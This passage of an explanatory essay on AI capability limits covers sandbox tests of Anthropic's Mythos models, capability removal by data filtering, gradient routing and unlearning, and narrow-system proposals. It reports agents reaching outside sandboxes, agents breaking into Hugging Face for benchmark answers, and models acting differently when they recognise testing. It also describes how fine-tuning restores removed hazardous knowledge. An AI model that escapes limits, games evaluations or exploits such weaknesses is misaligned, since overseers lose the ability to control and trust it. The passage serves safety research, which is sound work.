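Outside resources were involved about 12.6 times less often with Mythos 5.2 (3.1% versus 39%). If its extra ability alone would have doubled the rate to 78%, the new training must have cut the rate about 25-fold to reach 3.1%. If extra ability alone would have halved the rate, training needed to cut it only about sixfold. Both possibilities fit the published figures. Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models improved, though its researchers think that training them to respect boundaries may have helped.

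Separating the two effects would take a more controlled experiment. Anthropic could train models of several sizes on the same data with the same rewards, or train one model with and without the training on boundaries. Pan and colleagues came close to the first design, but with networks far simpler than Claude. Until someone runs such an experiment on modern models, the fairest reading is that good training can outweigh whatever harm extra ability does, at least in tests like these.

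### Is disposition the real hazard?

Many people would reply that extra ability is dangerous only if the system is disposed to use it harmfully. A skilled locksmith is no more likely than anyone else to burgle a house, and few people would feel safer if locksmiths knew less about locks.

The sandbox tests offer some direct support for this reply. When Anthropic's instructions described the sandbox, stated the limits and asked the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. The models' abilities hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from their disposition. This also qualifies the finding from FORTIS that written limits have little effect. The skill documents described what was allowed, but Anthropic's instructions also gave the model something acceptable to do when it hit a limit. The retailer could easily do the same by telling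 its assistant to pass any complaint it can't settle properly to a person.

Still, a model's ability affects how much harm a bad disposition can do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, describes the model as the company's best aligned at that point and also its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly. Its methods are also harder to follow, and people tend to supervise it less because it can do more by itself. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles.

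The reply also depends on being able to check a model's disposition. People have long experience with locksmiths, and a locksmith who commits burglary risks prison. Evidence about a new model comes mostly from tests, and even a perfect result can't rule out rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,700 trials, that is about 0.18%, or one in 570. A retailer whose assistant handles a million conversations a year could therefore see almost 1,800 failures without contradicting the test. The rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower, because Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting. But the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and nobody can be sure that they include the situations that matter.

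A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for measuring how often this recognition occurs but hardly estimating its effect on behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The awareness could have changed those choices in any direction, so the figure doesn't mean that the model was hiding bad behaviour 43% of the time. But it makes a low failure rate harder to interpret, and Mythos 5.2, the better-behaved model, also has the higher awareness figure.

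Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but someone has to search them well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins from its partner's tests. The search did not cover a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about conspicuous incidents such as break-ins, which leave traces like web addresses, but less reassuring about subtle shortcuts that look like normal work.

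It is also hard to tell why an agent misbehaved. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a benchmark, but METR's investigators later concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The reason for the misbehavior affects what developers should change in training. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones.

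Disposition is therefore the more immediate cause of harm, but developers can only partly verify it. They can measure fairly well how often a model takes common shortcuts on familiar tasks, because such failures are frequent enough to count. The retailer could do this by checking a few hundred closed complaints each month. Rare and serious misbehaviour is much harder to rule out, which helps explain why METR's October review relied more on the models' limited capabilities than on their alignment training. The retailer has no comparable way to rule out a one-in-a-million failure by its assistant, so it has good reason to limit the damage such a failure could do.

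## Removing unneeded capability from a model

The retailer can disconnect its assistant from the email system, but only someone who can change the model's weights can try to remove its microbiology knowledge. For a rented model, that is the company that trained it. Removing knowledge is the hardest form of capability minimization, which means deliberately removing, withholding or never building capability that a task does not need.

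Researchers have tried to remove unneeded capability at every stage, from choosing the training data to running the finished model. They have mostly targeted dangerous knowledge rather than everything a model's task doesn't require. Many of them measure success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The questions are fairly harmless, but a model that answers them well probably knows more dangerous things too. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

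### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep hazardous text out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, using a two-stage filter:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents about the hazardous subjects. A simple text search then approved every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, which was more than 90% of them.
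2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded the ones it judged hazardous.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so the researchers scored each answer separately to keep the models from comparing options. On this test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

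The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustment to the weights, whereas methods applied after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

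O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further than filtering by adding false documents about biological threats to the training data. They hoped to teach the models wrong answers, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

Anthropic has also tried filtering pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. The drop in accuracy was only about three percentage points, according to an unofficial summary of the paper, which gives 33.7% without filtering and about 30.8% with it. Those figures are consistent with a four-option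 test, where guessing would score 25% and the lead over guessing would have fallen from 8.7 points to 5.8. Because the unfiltered model was already close to guessing, the result provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

Discarding whole documents is also crude, because a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training software either ignored the model's predictions of those tokens or replaced the tokens themselves with a blank marker.

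When they blanked out the medical tokens, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they discarded whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

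Filtering seems better at removing precise knowledge than general tendencies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that filtering may do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues offer the plausible reason that a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, but can't explain a laboratory technique without knowing it. Filtering may also affect how well a model recognises harmful requests.

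The developer has to choose what to filter before training begins. If it later discovers another hazard, it must train a new model or use a different method.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Data filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the text O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier flagged was harmless. A more lenient filter would keep more of the useful text but let through more of the hazardous text.

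*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the model learn the unwanted material, but only in a part of the network that developers can later delete. During training, each example produces a gradient, which determines how the model's weights change. Normally every example can change every weight, but gradient routing lets certain examples change only certain weights.

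Shilov and colleagues developed this into a method they call Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They reserved about 3% or less of each layer for it and divided the articles into three groups:

- Articles labelled as biology could adjust only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of other articles, the software switched the reserved weights off, so the model learned to manage without them.
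- The remaining articles could adjust any weight, as in ordinary training.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of general ability, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Training took the equivalent of about 5% more computing.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, training on unlabelled text about the same subject mostly adjusts those weights too. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on about 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

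Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They used tiny models and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could answer questions or help someone with a task.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Each subject gets its own small module, and the provider can switch any combination of modules on or off when running the model. One such model behaved roughly like five models trained separately on filtered data. If this works at commercial scale, a provider could rent the same model to a hospital with the biology module on and to the retailer with it off.

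### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge or skills from a trained model. It costs much less than training a new model from scratch.

One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alters the numbers that pass between a model's layers. When the model reads hazardous text, RMU pushes those numbers towards a random direction, so that later layers receive something close to nonsense. When it reads other text, RMU keeps them near their original values. Training minimises the average of:

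‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h(other) − h₀(other)‖²

Here h stands for the numbers at a chosen layer and h₀ for the same numbers before unlearning. The random direction is u, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on three recent models. On Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters, RMU cut the score on hazardous biology from 83.2% to 44.1% and left the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 82.4%. A cruder method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. It cut the biology score to 25.0%, the same as guessing, but MMLU fell to 28.1% and the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems in the test.

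RMU looks like the clear winner until someone trains the model again. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | Hazardous biology after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
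| REX (Jin and colleagues' method) | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The RMU version regained most of its hazardous knowledge without training on any life science, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along, and RMU had mainly stopped the model from using it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

REX applies the idea of removable parts to an already trained model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer and trained the model so that mainly the new experts processed hazardous text and were updated by it. They then deleted the new experts and lightly applied RMU to the remaining model.

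A control experiment supports their account of why it works. On another of the three models, before the RMU step, deleting the new experts cut the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

The comparison in the table favors REX, though, because Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. Any hazardous knowledge that returned could collect in the experts they were about to delete. This is a fair test for a developer who plans to do more training before release. But someone who downloaded the finished model would fine-tune it without those experts, and the experiment didn't measure how quickly the knowledge would return in that case. Even with this advantage, the biology score on the Intern-S2 model rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

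### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that when the teacher has been through unlearning, the student can copy its behavior without inheriting the capabilities that the teacher still has but no longer shows.

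Their first experiment shows why behaviour is a poor guide to what a model has forgotten. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A student that started from random weights and copied the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

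The practical method therefore has two steps: unlearn, then distil into a fresh model. Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. They set the student's starting weights to:

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it starts from scratch. Values in between require less computing than starting from scratch but leave more of the old knowledge recoverable. At its strongest setting, the method was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

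The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model with about two billion parameters. The method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. They may be right, but confirming it would require a much larger distillation run.

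The student also copies the teacher's faults, including any unwanted skill that still shows in the teacher's answers after unlearning and any damage unlearning did to skills the developer wanted to keep. Still, developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and unlearning first would add little to the cost.

### Limiting how much of the model can run

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the knowledge in the model and deciding, for each request, how much of the model may run. Rauba and colleagues call this a least-privilege language model. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as how risky it looks. An allocator turns those signals into a privilege level, g, and an enforcer restricts the model's computation to that level. A company could do something similar by sending easy requests to a weaker model, but Rauba and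 colleagues want one model that can run at many levels.

The enforcer works on the weight matrices, the grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and at privilege level g it uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of B and each a is the matching row of A. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, and W(g) has a rank of at most g. Raising g by one adds a term and removes none, so a higher level always includes what the lower levels could do. At the highest level, the product approximates the original matrix. Cutting off the later terms without further training would badly degrade most models, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model jointly at full privilege and at randomly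 chosen lower levels.

The allocator then has a clear objective. It should make the average g as small as possible while keeping the average score on the task at or above a target, u₀:

minimise the average of g(x) over all requests x, subject to average score ≥ u₀

Suppose 90% of the retailer's requests need g = 100 and the other 10% need g = 700 (the figures are invented). A single setting must be 700 to answer every request, whereas an allocator that recognises the hard requests needs an average of only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 700 = 160. But if the retailer's target is to answer 90% of requests, the solution that uses the least privilege is to give every request 100 and fail all the hard ones, because the objective minimises privilege regardless of which customers go without an answer.

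Rauba and colleagues tested the idea on simple puzzles, such as checking whether the brackets in a string match. As g fell, a one-billion-parameter model became less accurate on hard puzzles well before it did on easy ones. An allocator that started with a low g and raised it when the model's answer seemed uncertain met the accuracy targets with less privilege on average than one that always used the maximum. However, it sometimes had to run the model several times.

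This limits how difficult a request the model can handle, but not necessarily what it knows about. At a low g, the model might still recall an easy but dangerous fact while failing to answer a complicated refund question. Rauba and colleagues therefore also tried to suppress particular subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. They lowered the rank of one part of the network at a time and found that most reductions made little difference, while a few reduced performance on specific subjects. By combining selected reductions, they could suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little loss in the other subjects they tested.

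This result comes from a very small model, and answering exam questions is very different from giving practical help. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that someone might recover a suppressed ability through adaptive prompting or fine-tuning. The protection also depends on who controls g. A customer on the retailer's website can't change it, but anyone who downloads the whole model can set it to the maximum. The allocator is another weak point because it has to judge requests that users may have disguised. Disguised questions got past most of the single-purpose agents that Lei and colleagues tested.

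### An attempt on a commercial model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how it did this or how much difference it made. It says that Opus 4.7's cyber skills are less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was more capable overall, so it would probably have been ahead anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without these efforts.

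Besides reducing Opus 4.7's cyber skill, Anthropic released the model with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals with legitimate needs to apply to a verification programme. It also advertised the model as notably better than its predecessor at advanced software engineering. These two aims are hard to combine, because a programmer who can find a flaw in order to fix it has much of the skill needed to exploit it.

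### Relearning

How much relearning matters depends on who can train the model. The retailer's customers can't fine-tune it because they can only type messages. Even shallow unlearning may be a useful obstacle to them, though Shilov and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing questions recovered unlearned information.

The retailer itself could undo the protection by accident. If it downloaded an unlearned model and fine-tuned it on old customer conversations, it might restore hazardous knowledge without noticing, as happened when Qwen3.5 was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same problem with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, but their filtered models were unaffected.

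A determined attacker who has the weights is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training data will be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Filtering is therefore a serious obstacle for an amateur, but probably not for a well-funded laboratory.

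The gap between filtering and unlearning may also widen as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after filtering, which blanked out medical tokens, as they did after RMU, an unlearning method. As model size increased, RMU became easier to reverse at a faster rate than filtering did.

Durable removal also helps a developer argue that a model is safe. If the model still fails at a task after a serious attempt to retrain it, the developer has fairly good evidence that the ability is missing and not just hidden. The developer can then argue that the model is unable to cause harms that require that ability, which is otherwise hard to show for a general model.

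### Information supplied at run time

A model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and asked each one with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's use of the abstract. It therefore complements filtering, which resists fine-tuning but doesn't keep the model from using text it is given. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

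This matters most for agents that can search the web. Removing microbiology from the retailer's assistant would achieve much less if the assistant could look it up, so the retailer should switch off web search as well. A customer could still paste in a technical article and ask for an explanation. But if the information is that easy to find, the customer could have read it without the assistant, which adds only its skill at explaining and applying it.

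A provider could even use this weakness to its advantage by removing the sensitive knowledge from the model, keeping it in a separate database, and connecting that database only for users it trusts. The provider could then control exactly who has access to the knowledge.

### How entangled are a model's abilities?

Two abilities are entangled if removing one damages the other. People often infer this from the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The three original models in Jin and colleagues' study fit the pattern, finishing in the same order on all three of these tests:

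| Original model | MMLU | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 | 85.0% | 83.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.4% | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 50.8% |

Three models are far too few to show how strong the correlation is, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't prove entanglement. Pupils who do well in French often do well in mathematics, perhaps because they go to good schools, but someone can forget all their French without getting worse at algebra. Likewise, a model trained on more text may improve at everything even if its skills are separate.

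Experiments that remove an ability are better evidence, and they suggest that the removal mostly weakens closely related abilities. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of their model's training data, the model got slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, MMLU scores fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points. Biology and health make up only 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline.

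In one exception, removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 cut its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although the two subjects have little obvious connection. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the score back to 69.9%, so the removal had probably done some general damage that was easy to repair.

On this evidence, a provider could probably remove knowledge of microbiology from the retailer's assistant without making it noticeably worse at answering questions about parcels. Programming would be harder to remove, because the assistant may need related skills to read an error message or fill in a form for one of its tools. Bengio and colleagues use coding to illustrate the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the same skill helps both legitimate users and attackers.

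Benchmarks can also miss damage to a model, just as test suites can miss damage to debloated software. O'Brien and colleagues warn that discarding so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

### Removing everything that is not on the list

Nearly all of these experiments start with a list of things to remove, such as weapons biology, medicine or Korean. Least privilege instead starts with a list of what the task needs and excludes everything else. If the retailer removed every known hazard, its assistant could still write Python, discuss the French Revolution and do many other things that have nothing to do with parcels.

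Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for starting with no access applies here too, because developers usually notice sooner when they have forgotten to allow something the task needs than when they have forgotten to block something dangerous. Hernandez favours this approach for language models and tested filters that act on individual features of a model's internal activity. The filters were safer than instructions or light fine-tuning, but could still be improved.

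None of the experiments described here removes everything outside a specification from a model of the size that companies deploy. Rauba and colleagues come closest in their aim, since their allocator is meant to give each request no more capability than it needs. But their general control limits difficulty, not subject matter, and when they targeted subjects, they returned to naming the ones to suppress. Jin and colleagues removed only one hazardous subject at a time from the largest models they studied.

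The obstacle may be partly one of principle, because someone would have to write down what answering order questions requires. Much of that is general ability, such as understanding sarcasm, following a confused story or noticing that a customer has mixed up two parcels. A model probably learns those abilities from text on many subjects unrelated to shopping. A developer could avoid writing the list by distilling a general model into a student trained only on conversations about orders. The student would have few unneeded functions, but it might fail on messages unlike its training examples.

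## Narrower systems and restricted access

A developer can build a narrow system from the start, or keep a general model and restrict who may use its riskier abilities, instead of removing those abilities one at a time. Much of the case for narrow design comes from people worried about AI far more powerful than a shop would need, but parts of it also apply to ordinary products.

### Limiting how an AI searches

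Arbital's *Minimality principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, is about the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The entry assumes that a slightly more powerful AI would be slightly more dangerous at that stage. It therefore recommends that the builders choose the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world.

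According to Arbital, a plan's danger depends on the thinking it requires from the AI, not on how risky its physical steps look. A plan consisting entirely of polite emails could therefore be more dangerous than a plan to demolish a building, if the emails require the AI to work out how to manipulate people and the demolition needs only routine calculation.

Some kinds of thinking may be dangerous but occasionally necessary, and Arbital recommends that an AI do as little of them as possible. The main example is searching every field of knowledge for a way to reach a goal. Suppose the retailer's assistant has to reduce complaints. If it searches only within customer service, it might suggest clearer delivery estimates, but if it searches every field, it might find that hiding the complaint form reduces complaints more. Arbital proposes something close to least privilege for thinking, in which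 most searches stay within one field, and wider ones are rare, are visible to the programmers, and require permission each time.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that an AI with a limited task may need only limited abilities and resources. The designers can then follow the rule "don't run the search" instead of having to ensure that a dangerous search returns a safe answer.

The same entry raises two objections to its own idea. First, extra ability and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with a modest task could still have reason to acquire them, and its designers would have to prevent this in many places. Second, skill in a particular field often comes from a more general architecture. An AGI would not have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers could not simply make it better at thinking about one than the other.

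The removal experiments partly answer the objection about modules. For example, Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of a model's training data without making the model worse at the humanities. But the experiments removed knowledge of a subject, whereas the worry raised on Arbital is about the ability to find and pursue strategies. None of the experiments left a model good at planning in one field and bad at it in another.

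### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers could provide everything people want from AGI without building an AGI agent. They would build separate systems for bounded tasks, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, along with systems that develop new services on request. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services". It would be general because it could keep adding services, without any single service having to be general.

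A translation system takes in text, outputs text and stops. More knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would make it a better translator, and Drexler sees little danger in that as long as the system uses the knowledge only to translate. He therefore cares more about limiting the task than the knowledge. This resembles the argument that it is easier to show that a huge model is harmless if it can output only two numbers, although a translator's output is much less constrained.

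Drexler also expected competition to eliminate unneeded functions, because developers would not spend training time and computing on abilities a task didn't need. He predicted that skills far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", so a translation system, for example, would not be able to guide a vehicle. This has turned out to be wrong for products built on rented models. Chipotle's ordering bot, for example, wrote Python. Drexler's reasoning works if developers train a separate system for each task, but not if one company trains a general model to suit thousands of customers.

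Drexler's related point about information has held up better. A system can't use facts that it has never received and can't work out. For example, he observes that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data fit this well, because they lacked the biological information that had been filtered out until someone supplied it.

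Dividing the work among services also makes it easier to monitor. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services that prepare and deliver food. A call to a service that synthesises neurotoxins could set off a warning, even if nobody understood the inner workings of either system. He also suggests having some services criticise what others propose.

The retailer could similarly use one component to look up orders, another to draft replies and a third to check refunds against its policy. If the refund checker tried to retrieve the full list of customer addresses, the attempt would be easy to spot.

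Drexler doesn't think this would make AI safe. Criminals could use the services too, and a combination of services might start to behave like an agent nobody meant to build. He admits there is no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he wants more research on how to avoid such combinations.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, offers a way to decide which systems need the most control. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he revised in March 2025, he argues that the worst risks arise where three properties coincide:

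- **Autonomy.** The system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality.** It has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence.** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

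AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence. Aguirre classifies GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as strong only in generality. His proposed rules become stricter as the properties accumulate:

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
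| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Above a cap on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The cap would be 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second for running the system, and countries could raise it by agreement. No system had reached the training limit when Aguirre proposed it. He accepts that the amount of computation is an imperfect measure of capability and that better algorithms could make the cap less useful.

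Rules like these take years to pass, so Aguirre would begin with liability, the law on who pays for harm. In the United States, someone who sues over a harmful product would by default have to show that a company was at fault. For systems that are strong in all three properties, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from anyone responsible for the product. If an agent caused $10 million of damage, either the model's developer or the company that turned the model into an agent could have to pay all of it, and the two would then settle their shares between themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

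A developer could return to ordinary liability through one of several "safe harbours" by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, or that the system used no more than a tenth of the computing allowed under the cap. For most of these, the developer would submit a safety case to a government agency or an accredited auditor. The scheme is attractive because it would give companies a financial reason to leave out abilities their products don't need, without anyone having to write a list of banned abilities.

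The three properties may be hard to separate, though. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. The retailer's assistant only answers questions about parcels, but its underlying model is general, matches experts at many tasks and runs as an agent in other products. The model would probably count as strong in all three properties under Aguirre's definitions.

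A narrow, passive system can also be dangerous. Aguirre's own example is an expert virology AI, which he would move to a stricter tier. Counting a system's properties is a reasonable way to judge the risk that people lose control of it, but a poor way to judge what harm someone could deliberately do with it.

After a conference in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a statement of research priorities that matches a type of remedy to each of the three properties. Developers can limit autonomy by running agents in sandboxes, generality by unlearning, and intelligence by using systems whose ability fits the difficulty and danger of the job. The contributors warn that these methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

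They also give the example of a future self-driving car that drives better than any human. It would be autonomous and intelligent, but they consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could do nothing except drive. It could still hit someone. Limiting intelligence is the most debatable of their three remedies because it would reduce margin as well as unneeded functions. They reason that many people ask AI systems for simple things, such as a fact or a summary, that don't require the best model.

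### Preferring a narrow tool

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) propose a simpler rule for police forces. A force should prefer a narrow tool if one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. A force that chooses a general model should record why no narrow tool would do. Relins and Birks expect that in many cases there won't be a viable narrow tool.

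Supporters of narrow tools prefer them mainly because it is easier to find out how well they work. Developers of a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person have to define a correct answer, collect labelled examples and count the errors. They can then check whether the system makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another. A summary of a witness statement is harder to test because it has no single correct version and can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true. An officer who wants to check it properly has to read the full statement, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

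This doesn't make narrow tools safe. Relins and Birks acknowledge that such tools have a poor record in criminal justice, but researchers could document many of the failures because each tool had a single task and a measurable output.

They also insist that the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper". If a general model performs any step in a process, such as extracting names from a report, they would treat the whole system as general-purpose. That seems too strict when the step has a fixed set of possible outputs. Suppose a general model may only assign each incident report to one of six categories. The force could label 1,000 reports by hand, count the model's mistakes and compare them across groups, just as it would with a narrow tool. The rule makes more sense when the model produces free text, and it is a useful reminder that the supplier can change the model, in which case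 the force would have to repeat the test.

Relins and Birks go further and call for a pause on all operational use of general models in policing until there is enough evidence about how they behave in particular police tasks. A retailer has less reason to wait, because its mistakes seldom deprive anyone of their liberty. But it could easily favor narrow tools too. An ordinary tracking page can tell customers where their parcels are without any AI, so the assistant would only have to handle questions the page can't answer.

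### Would general agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that limited tools will lose out to agents. If a tool has to wait a minute for someone to approve each action, a 20-step task takes at least 20 minutes, however fast the model is. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what information to gather, which experiments to run and how long to think. If so, a company that sticks to limited tools will fall behind competitors that use agents.

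Drexler replies that customers pay for particular services, and no service needs every ability. He also sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters less for them and people have time to evaluate advice. His services can include agents with bounded tasks. He writes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", but he means agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, so the success of today's coding agents doesn't refute him.

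Still, the market has moved more in Branwen's direction. Companies released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, and these agents mostly run on general models, not on the specialised components that Drexler had in mind. Neither Drexler nor Aguirre can count on narrow systems to prevail without intervention. Drexler thinks that someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, and Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change what companies have an incentive to build.

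Branwen's argument is weaker for an individual buyer. The retailer competes to sell shoes, so it won't lose customers to a rival just because the rival's assistant can also run a research project.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose the retailer does build its assistant from narrow components and checks that each one is safe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that the assembled system can still be unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, which in the retailer's case could be:

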